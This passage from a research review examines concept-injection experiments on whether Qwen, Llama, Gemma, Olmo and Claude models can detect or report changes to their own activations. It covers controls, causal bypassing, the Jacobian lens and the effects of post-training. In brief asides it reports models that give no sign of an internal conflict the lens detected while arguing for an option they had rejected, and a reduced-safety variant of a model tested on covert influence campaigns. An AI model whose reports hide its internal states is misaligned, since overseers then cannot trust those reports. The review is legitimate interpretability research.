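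When the injection was made in the early layers, however, both models answered yes more often about themselves than about the other AI. The difference reached 51 percentage points for Qwen at layer 25 and 15 points for Llama at layer 40. The two researchers first took this as evidence that the models had direct access to their internal states.

They have since lost confidence in that interpretation, because the question about the other AI came with a much longer prompt than the question about Qwen itself. When they gave Qwen an equally long prompt with a transcript of its own conversation, it reported few early-layer injections into itself, even when they asked what it detected "based on your current internals". They then wrote a short version of the question about another AI, and Qwen said yes far more often than with the long one. In many cases it still said yes significantly less often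 than when the question was about itself, so some of the difference may be real. But the short version relied on an unfamiliar third speaker called "Chat", which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

Another of their experiments is less vulnerable to the problem of length, because the prompts it compared were about equally long. They replaced the model's prewritten "Ok." with the injected concept, so that the model appeared to have answered the researcher's introduction with "Blood." Without an injection, this answer is plainly odd, and 58% of the time Qwen inferred that another AI that had given it must have received a thought. With the injection, that rate fell to as low as 34%, presumably because the word no longer seemed so out of place. If Qwen also judged itself by how odd the text looked, the injection should have made it report fewer injections into itself, but it reported more.

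Neither Qwen nor Llama ever reported an injected thought merely because its reply was "Blood." This result may be relevant to post-training. If these models have a strong default of answering "no," like Gemma's, an odd word in the text is evidently not enough to overcome it, but an injection sometimes is.

### Changed activations and changed text

Some critics think a test of introspection must meet two conditions. It must require privileged access, meaning that nobody could find the answer from the input alone. It must also require second-order computation, in which the model represents something about one of its own representations. Using another state as input is not enough, since every layer of the network does that.

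Experiments by Ji-An and colleagues may fail the first condition. The model reads a series of sentences, each with a label computed from the model's own activations, and then has to predict the label for a new sentence. Hahami and colleagues had already suggested that success on this task might be pattern matching. The critics tested this by training simple classifiers on 100 to 400 of the sentences. The classifiers were given only the vectors that represent the words before the network's layers process them, but they predicted the labels as well as the models did. When the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models did no better than a baseline.

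The critics found the same problem in a task where a model predicts how strongly its activations encode each of two rival answers, such as Paris and London as the place where someone worked. A classifier that saw only the names did at least as well as the model, so the task can be solved without privileged access. Because the classifier had 450 training examples and the model had seen only 30, the comparison doesn't establish how the model made its predictions.

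Concept injection meets the first condition by design, so the critics asked whether models detect injections specifically or anything irregular. They added a third kind of trial, which left the activations unchanged but began the prompt with about twenty lines telling the model it was obsessed with some concept and had to mention it in every response.

When the only possible answers were an injected thought or nothing, Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought on 10.9% of injection trials, 48.5% of trials with the obsessive prompt and none of the control trials. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had changed. Answering yes is somewhat reasonable when the prompt includes "You can't stop thinking about sushi" and the question is whether someone has put a thought into the model's mind.

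The critics then added "prompt manipulation" as a possible answer. These are Llama 3.1 70B's answers with one of the two prompts they used:

| What the researchers did | Model answers "nothing" | Model answers "injected thought" | Model answers "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the obsessive text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

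Llama more often answered that the prompt had been manipulated when the researchers had injected a concept than when they had manipulated the prompt. Llama did about as badly with the other wording, and Qwen3 32B mostly answered "nothing". The critics conclude that the models may be sensitive only to irregularity in general, and that Lindsey's test cannot show more than that.

The conclusion about Lindsey's test is fair, but the experiment is weaker evidence about what the models can access. Anyone can recognize the obsessive text as a manipulation by reading it, without introspection. Llama missed it on most trials, so it may have been bad at sorting trials into three types. Its answers were also not random, since it answered "injected thought" more than twice as often for real injections as for manipulated prompts, although the results varied a lot between concepts.

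The layer where the vector is injected matters too. Llama's best results came from injections at layer 2 of 80, where adding a vector may be much like changing the words in the input. The critics found no better results at later layers, but they tested only ten layers and five injection strengths. They also accept that a model could monitor its own states without knowing whether a change came from the text or from an intervention.

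Even a perfect score would not show whether the second condition is met. Suppose an injection makes an activation unusually large, and a feature that responds to large activations makes the model more likely to say that someone has altered it. The report would be accurate and would depend on the altered state, but the feature might not represent anything about the model's mind. Size alone does not seem to be the cue in Gemma, where larger vectors were, if anything, slightly harder to detect, but some other simple cue could have the same effect.

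The case for second-order computation would be stronger if a detector responded to many kinds of abnormality and the model used its output for other purposes, such as lowering confidence in its answers. The evidence from trained detectors is not very encouraging. Rivera and Africa's models missed most concept vectors that pointed away from the ones they had trained on, and detection training did not improve Gemma's performance on related tasks. However, these models were trained on the detection task itself, so the results may not apply to detectors that arise from ordinary post-training.

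### When the intervention writes the report

An intervention can also make a model report its internal state accurately without that state causing the report. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. In introspection, the intervention changes the state, which then causes the report, whereas in causal bypassing the intervention changes the state and causes the report by separate routes. For example, training a model to take risks can, by a separate route, also make it call itself "risk-seeking".

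Naming an injected concept has the same weakness, since the vector makes the right word more likely. Detection is harder to explain this way. A vector for "ocean" has nothing to do with receiving injections, so it is not obvious why it would directly produce the claim "I detect an injected thought". For this reason, Morris and Plunkett originally considered Lindsey's detection test the only experiment they knew of that ruled out causal bypassing.

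A reader of Morris and Plunkett's post replied with a story about a playwright who will win $1,000 for working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play. In one scene, a neurosurgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks what the patient feels. The playwright has the patient report feeling something and describe an aardvark, regardless of what the patient would have felt. A model injected with the concept of the ocean might similarly report an injection only because doing so leads to a mention of the ocean. Morris and Plunkett then added a note that detection might not avoid the problem after all.

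Lindsey's modified prompt let Opus 4.1 talk about a concept of its choice even if it detected no injected thought, which removes much of the incentive to say yes. In the discussion, either Plunkett or Morris proposed a harder version, in which the researcher says that any injected thought will be about one concept and then injects another. If the injected concept were the ocean, a model that says yes only to bring up the ocean would have less reason to do so.

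Lederman and Mahowald's results provide another reply, at least for Qwen. A model that says yes in order to mention the ocean should then mention the ocean, but Qwen usually said "apple". It also kept reporting injections when the vector was no longer active during its answer, although it then mentioned the concept much less. The playwright story could still explain some of the cases in which a model names the right concept. So could a general push towards yes, of the kind that *Introspection or entropy?* investigates, which would be another form of bypassing.

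Looking inside the network is a more direct way to check for a bypass. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) did this for learned preferences in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. Using the method of Plunkett's earlier study, they trained Qwen3 32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, then compared the weights the model reported using in its choices with the weights it actually used. At an early checkpoint, the model chose well (its weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.82), but its reports correlated with its own weights at only 0.25. By a later checkpoint, the correlation between its reports and its own weights had risen to 0.83, although the model was never trained to report them.

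Atkinson and colleagues then taught each checkpoint the preferences of new characters and estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the choices and to the reports. If the choices and reports have the same cause, the same parts should matter for both. The average similarity between the two patterns of contributions, where 1 means identical, was 0.34 for 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 for 32 with inaccurate ones. In the models with accurate reports, the choices and reports both depended most on layer 38. In the others, the choices depended most on layer 49, which may be too late in the network for the parts that put preferences into words to use.

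This is good evidence that the accurate reports drew on some of the same information as the choices. As in Plunkett's earlier study, the model might still be retrieving a stored preference. But the two checkpoints came from the same training run and differed mainly in how long they had been trained, so further training can change whether a model's self-reports are connected to what they describe, not just how willing it is to give them. The method could in principle be adapted to compare variants before and after DPO.

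### The case for a limited kind of introspection

None of these objections shows that models lack introspection in every sense. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan deliberately chose a "lightweight" definition. It does not require the mind to be directly present to itself, and philosophers dispute whether even human minds are. If an anomaly in a model's activations causes the model to report it, the model could meet this definition even if it cannot identify the anomaly. *Introspection or entropy?* is sceptical of the detection results but accepts them as evidence of accuracy and grounding, two of Lindsey's four criteria.

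Lindsey would go further, because he thinks saying yes takes a step of processing beyond the injected concept. The Gemma circuit described in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* partly supports him, but even a complex computation can be first-order.

Inventing the content of a thought does not rule out introspection either, if we judge models by the standard we apply to people. Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to those of the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often make up explanations of their own mental processes. By this comparison, a model that names "apple" as the injected thought has detected the injection and guessed its content.

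Detecting an injection is less likely to count as introspection under stricter definitions. Song and colleagues require the model to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with as little computation. In Ferrara's experiments, a simple probe distinguished altered from unaltered runs far better than the models' own answers did, and reading one layer takes less computation than producing an answer (not counting the computation used to train the probe). If the same is true of concept injection, which seems likely, models that miss half or more of the injections do not introspect in this sense. The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes introspection as perceiving and reflecting on one's own mental states. A bare report that something is unusual involves very little reflection. The essay also warns that people are inclined to read too much into suggestive results.

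Evidence for introspection also comes from work that doesn't use concept injection. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) treats introspection as a model's reasoning about its own policy, or how it tends to respond, and introduces a benchmark meant to separate this from what an outsider could infer. It reports that leading models have privileged access to their policies and that this ability arises without explicit training. But performance did not transfer easily between tasks, so a good score on the benchmark would be weak evidence that a model can detect injected concepts.

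On present evidence, DPO is best described as having improved Olmo's ability to report that something is abnormal. Whether this counts as "introspection" depends mostly on the definition. Nobody has settled the empirical question of how specific this ability is to the model's own activations.

### What one variant of each model leaves untested

Most of these experiments used a single post-trained variant of each open model. Lederman and Mahowald tested the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 405B and a Qwen model with its reasoning mode switched off. The experiments on judging strength used one Instruct model, and those with the obsessive prompt used the post-trained versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They therefore show what some post-trained models respond to, but not when in training that sensitivity arose.

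The base models might already be sensitive to strange text, and DPO might only stop them from saying yes when nothing is unusual. Or DPO might connect the model's report more closely to changes in its activations. Running the obsessive-prompt trials on the Olmo checkpoints from before and after DPO could help distinguish these possibilities. If reports of an injected thought became more common, relative to control trials, for both injections and manipulated prompts, DPO would seem to have improved a general ability to detect that something is unusual. An increase only for injections would be stronger evidence that DPO had made the model better at reporting on its own activations.

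Studies could also compare the variants' default guesses. The helpful-only version of Opus 4 also named "apple" when nothing had been injected, so the words a variant makes up in such cases may come from the same set as its wrong guesses. If DPO changed how often Olmo reported an injection but not its guesses, that would support the view that post-training affects detection much more than it affects access to content.

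## What results from one variant support about language models in general

A result from one variant supports a broader claim only with a further assumption, and how strong that assumption must be depends on the claim. Showing that some model can detect an injected concept requires far weaker assumptions than showing that a particular model can't, that the ability grows as models improve, or that open models work the way Claude does.

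### "Some model can do this"

One variant that passes is enough to support this claim, as long as the controls rule out other explanations for its result. If one person runs a mile in under four minutes, people can do it, however many others fail. So it doesn't matter here that the helpful-only Opus 4 made up thoughts about carousels, or that no Claude base model passed.

Production Opus 4.1 is the best candidate among the Claude models because Lindsey ran extra checks on it, such as the unrelated questions and the prompt that let it mention bread after either answer. These checks support the fairly narrow claim that the model reported and named about a fifth of the injected concepts when it was asked one particular question and the injection was at a suitable layer and strength.

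A high detection rate cannot establish the much bigger claim that some model can monitor its own mind. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?*, that would take an experiment in which a model that represents its own states would answer differently from one that merely responds to them.

*Latent Introspection* shows how much the result for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters depends on the controls. With the document that explains how introspection might work, an injection raised the probability of "yes" to the detection question by 39.1 percentage points. It shifted answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 points, and random noise of the same size as a concept vector had almost no effect. But injections shifted answers to questions that Qwen often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Under several prompts, those answers shifted more than the answers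 about injections. Part of the effect may therefore occur whenever the model is unsure.

In another experiment on the same model, Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts and had Qwen identify it from a list, so guessing would be right 11% of the time. Under the best of 24 prompts, Qwen correctly picked "programming" 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but it never picked "cats" or "bread" when those were the right answers. General disturbance could not produce this pattern. However, the researchers read these choices from layer 62 of 64, before the last layers weakened the signal. The choices therefore show what information the network had, not exactly what Qwen would have answered.

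Results from fine-tuned variants such as Ferrara's Qwen support only the claim that a network of that kind can learn the task. The more interesting claim, that some model can detect injections without having practised, also assumes that the model's training data included no such practice, and only Anthropic can check that for Claude.

### "This model cannot do it"

A failed test counts against a model only to the extent that the test would have revealed the ability if the model had it. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model has the ability or lacks it, and that a model without it never passes. If the test reveals an existing ability with probability *s*, then after a failure

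P(has the ability) = (1 − s) / (2 − s)

A failure reduces the probability from 50% to 9% if *s* is 90%, but only to 44% if *s* is 20%.

For a production model, *s* may be low because post-training has taught the model to deny having thoughts. The prompt matters too. Without the explanatory document, an injection raised Qwen's probability of answering yes by only 0.1 percentage points. A researcher sampling answers would need roughly 40,000 trials with an injection and 40,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Anyone who tried only that prompt would probably have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

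Small samples are another reason for caution. Lindsey ran 50 trials at each setting, and a model with a true success rate of 3% would have about a 22% chance of no successes in 50 trials. He also notes that a model could introspect without showing it in its answers, as people who cannot speak or write presumably do.

With base models, the more serious worry is that the prompt doesn't suit them. Researchers could check this by using the same transcript format to ask about something the model can read, such as whether an earlier sentence mentioned bread. If the base model's answers didn't depend on that either, the format could explain its failure with injections. If it answered the reading question well and still failed with injections, that would be much stronger evidence that it can't detect them. The Olmo base model could locate an altered sentence, so failing one kind of question does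 not imply failing all of them.

One of the better negative results comes from the smallest Llama model that Hahami and colleagues tested. Before training, it did little or no better than chance at locating injections and comparing their strengths, even at its best settings. Trained denials are unlikely to interfere much with either task. It would still help to know whether such a small model can answer a question of the same form about an ordinary feature, such as which sentence mentions an animal.

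### "The ability grows with capability"

The most capable models Lindsey tested, Opus 4 and 4.1, did best. He takes this as a sign that general improvements in intelligence help introspection, and he thinks the ability may continue to develop. To conclude from the scores that intelligence helps introspection, we have to assume that nothing else that affects the scores changed along with capability.

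The ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, even before we consider post-training. If capability were unrelated to the score, the two most capable of the nine models would still take the top two places one time in 36. That would be fairly convincing if the two models were independent, but Opus 4.1 is an update of Opus 4. If we count them as one model, the most capable of the eight would come first by chance one time in eight. The other production models showed no strong relation between capability and score.

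Model generations also differ in post-training. Sonnet 4 is smaller than Opus 4 but belongs to the same generation, so comparing them should remove some of these differences. Opus 4 did better on the detection question, but both stood out from older models when Lindsey just asked what they were thinking about. This pattern could result from greater capability or from a change in how Anthropic post-trained that whole generation.

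Open model families offer a better comparison, since one developer trains several sizes in similar ways. Hahami and colleagues found that larger models generally did better at their two tasks. In one set of tests on injection strength, Gemma 4 models with about 2, 4 and 26 billion parameters scored about 85%, 90% and 95%, where guessing would give 50%. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 4 billion of its parameters at a time. If its five-point gain over the 4-billion model is real, it comes from having more parameters to choose from rather than from much more computation per token.

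The Llama results are more striking, because further training reversed the order.

| Llama model | Best setting, five sentences (chance 20%) | Average, ten sentences (chance 10%) | Same average after training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 20% or less | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| 3 billion | About 65% | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| 8 billion | About 88% | 16.8% | 28.3% |

In the first two columns of results, the score rises with model size. After all three models had trained on locating injections, the smallest did best by a wide margin. Hahami and colleagues conclude that size alone does not fix the ability. It also seems reasonable to draw the stronger conclusion that an apparent size trend can depend on the models' training. These results don't show that the smallest model is the best at introspection in general, because the trained scores are averages over many layers and strengths,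 and all three models reached 100% at their best settings.

The details of the evaluation also matter. The 3-billion-parameter model peaked at about 65% with five sentences, but before any training on the task it reached 100% with ten, which should be harder. The two evaluations used different ranges of injection strength. Hahami and colleagues label the 8-billion-parameter model as Llama 3.1 in one place and Llama 3.2 in another, so the comparison may mix two generations.

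A convincing test of this claim would give base models of several sizes the same post-training, then measure how well each model's answers separate injection trials from control trials at several response thresholds. Repeating the test with a second post-training recipe would show whether the trend still holds.

### Results from newer Claude models

Anthropic has since tested concept injection on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released after Lindsey's experiments, and published the results in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). The study is mainly about which internal representations a model can put into words.

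To find them, the researchers developed the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change to an activation at one position affects the final layer at that position and all later ones, then averaged over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Applying J to an activation, followed by the model's usual output step, gives a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The researchers call the part of the activation made up of directions for a few such words the J-space. On average, it contains words the model could use if the occasion arose, whether or not it is about to say them.

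In the injection experiment, the researchers wrote the beginning of Sonnet 4.5's answer, including a claim to have detected a thought. Without an injection, the model's most likely next word was "elephant", one of the two words that the helpful-only Opus 4 most often invented on control trials. "Elephant" had already appeared in the lens's readout of the activations over the question. When the researchers injected the direction for another word over the question, the model named that word in most trials.

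This result can't be compared with the 20% for Opus 4.1, because the test did not require a yes-or-no answer from Sonnet 4.5. It therefore provides no evidence that detection improved between the two models. The test resembles the forced identification that Macar and colleagues used on Gemma.

The study also raises a problem for comparing models by injection strength. The researchers made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but when they scaled both parts to the same size, the J-space part produced nearly all the correct reports. The remainder produced few, even at several times the strength. If the J-space share differs between models or variants, vectors of equal strength may carry much more reportable content in one than in another, and the scores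 will differ for that reason alone.

Capability did seem to matter for control over internal states. When told to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence, larger Claude models tended to represent it in the J-space more often than smaller ones. This task is different from detecting an injection, and in Lindsey's similar experiment, older models typically showed a larger gap between the "think" and "don't think" instructions.

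Results from models trained after 2025 are also harder to interpret, because these models may have seen descriptions of concept injection during pretraining. The document that helped Qwen a lot included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The same document made Llama 3.3 70B worse, and seeing a text in training is not the same as having it in the prompt. Still, if a future Claude scores higher, one possible reason will be that its training data described the test and what a successful answer looks like.

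### What post-training changed in the J-space

The July study also compares a production model with its base model. Anthropic's summary of the study, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), says that the J-space already exists after pretraining, but post-training changes what it contains. This comparison covers what the lens finds in the two models, not how often they report injected concepts.

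In one example, a user says that their pain has gone after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. While the production model was still reading this, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". In the base model it showed "pain", "now" and "feels", the same words as for a normal dose. Both models then wrote similar answers, but the production model had apparently begun to form the assistant's reaction earlier.

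Another experiment comes closer to self-monitoring. The researchers told both models not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. Both nearly always failed, since the concept still appeared in the J-space. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared on 93% of trials in the production model and 17% in the base model, while "damn" appeared on 82% and 30%. Neither kind of word appeared when the models were told to think about the concept.

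The researchers suggest only tentatively that post-training taught the model to notice its own lapses, because they did not show that the lapses caused words like "damn". An instruction to suppress a thought might evoke the idea of failure whether or not the suppression fails. One could test this by removing the forbidden concept from the activations and seeing whether "damn" also disappears.

The researchers also had the production model begin its answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected, for instance on whether to favour animal welfare or cheap food. The lens then detected "BUT" far more strongly than in the base model, yet in 88% of cases the production model went on to argue for the option without objecting. This bears on failed tests because those answers gave no sign of whatever conflict the lens had detected.

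Post-training therefore changes what else is in the J-space when an injection arrives, and it can also change the model's willingness to report the injection and its mechanism for detecting it. This matters when comparing variants because an injected "bread" might stand out more, or less, among the assistant's reactions than among a base model's guesses about the next words.

### "What holds for Claude holds for open models"

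This inference assumes that the models share whatever produces the result. That assumption looks fairly safe for the broad finding. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* lists replications of injection detection in open models by Vogel and by Lederman and Mahowald, and adds its own. The base models of Claude, Gemma and Olmo also all fail to separate the two kinds of trial.

More specific findings are less likely to carry over to other models. The explanatory document in *Latent Introspection* helped two Qwen models but hurt Llama 3.3 70B, which moved Llama from the most accurate of the three to the least. Testing with only one of these prompts would have produced a clear ranking without showing that it depended on the prompt. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, prompts that improved detection also tended to help the model identify the concept, with a correlation of 0.68, which suggested that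 both relied on a common ability. In the other two models, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.19, and neither was significant. The pattern did not extend even to the larger Qwen model, though the smaller one had also been specialised for programming.

Arguing from open models to Claude has the same weakness. Hahami and colleagues found a bias towards answering yes in a small Llama model, but this bias did not appear when Lindsey tested Opus 4.1 with unrelated questions. Hahami and colleagues suggest that it may not arise in models with enough capacity. The circuit that Macar and colleagues found in Gemma is a good hypothesis about Claude, but Claude could reach similar scores through a different mechanism.

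Outsiders cannot test that hypothesis without access to Claude's activations. They also cannot closely reproduce the comparison with an open model, because they don't know exactly how Anthropic's production and helpful-only training differ, but they can study the closest available equivalents, such as the Olmo checkpoints. Anthropic has released code for the Jacobian lens and helped set up a demonstration on open models, so outsiders could check whether post-training changes the J-space of those models in the same way.

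### Who has to show that Claude is different

Shiller argues that the burden of proof falls on researchers with special access. The argument comes from the December 2026 review for Eleos AI, an organisation that studies whether AI systems could have morally relevant minds. The review tests explanations that don't involve introspection. It also examines the relationship between accurate answers and denials of mental states that come from a model's identity as an AI.

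Shiller argues that once simpler explanations work for similar behaviour in open models, they become serious candidates for Claude too, even if not every result in open models holds for Claude. The argument assumes, as Shiller openly states, that we should not take introspection for granted as a likely product of current training. Someone who expected training to produce introspection would need less persuading that Claude has it. Shiller also says that we cannot yet draw definitive conclusions.

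Lindsey reads the evidence more favourably, concluding that current models have some functional awareness of their internal states, but he stresses that it is highly unreliable and depends on context. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) says more cautiously that Lindsey's experiment "looked a lot like introspection". It adds that researchers still disagree about human introspection, which some regard as closely related to consciousness and others as an elaborate illusion.

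Lindsey and Shiller disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Shiller doubts that the evidence establishes true metacognitive access, and Lindsey agrees that he has not directly demonstrated the metacognitive representation his own definition requires. They still disagree mostly about how much Lindsey's controls rule out. Shiller seems right to ask for stronger controls, because the most informative checks in open models came after Lindsey's paper. These include absurd questions in the same format as the detection prompt, and trials in which researchers alter the text instead of the activations.

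Anthropic could run these checks on Opus 4.1 and its helpful-only version. It also continues to make such versions of newer models, and in September 2026 it reported using "a helpful-only variant with reduced safety training" of Claude Opus 5.5 to test how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. If Anthropic published the yes and no probabilities from every injection and control trial for both versions of a model, outsiders could compare the two versions at any response threshold without access to the weights.
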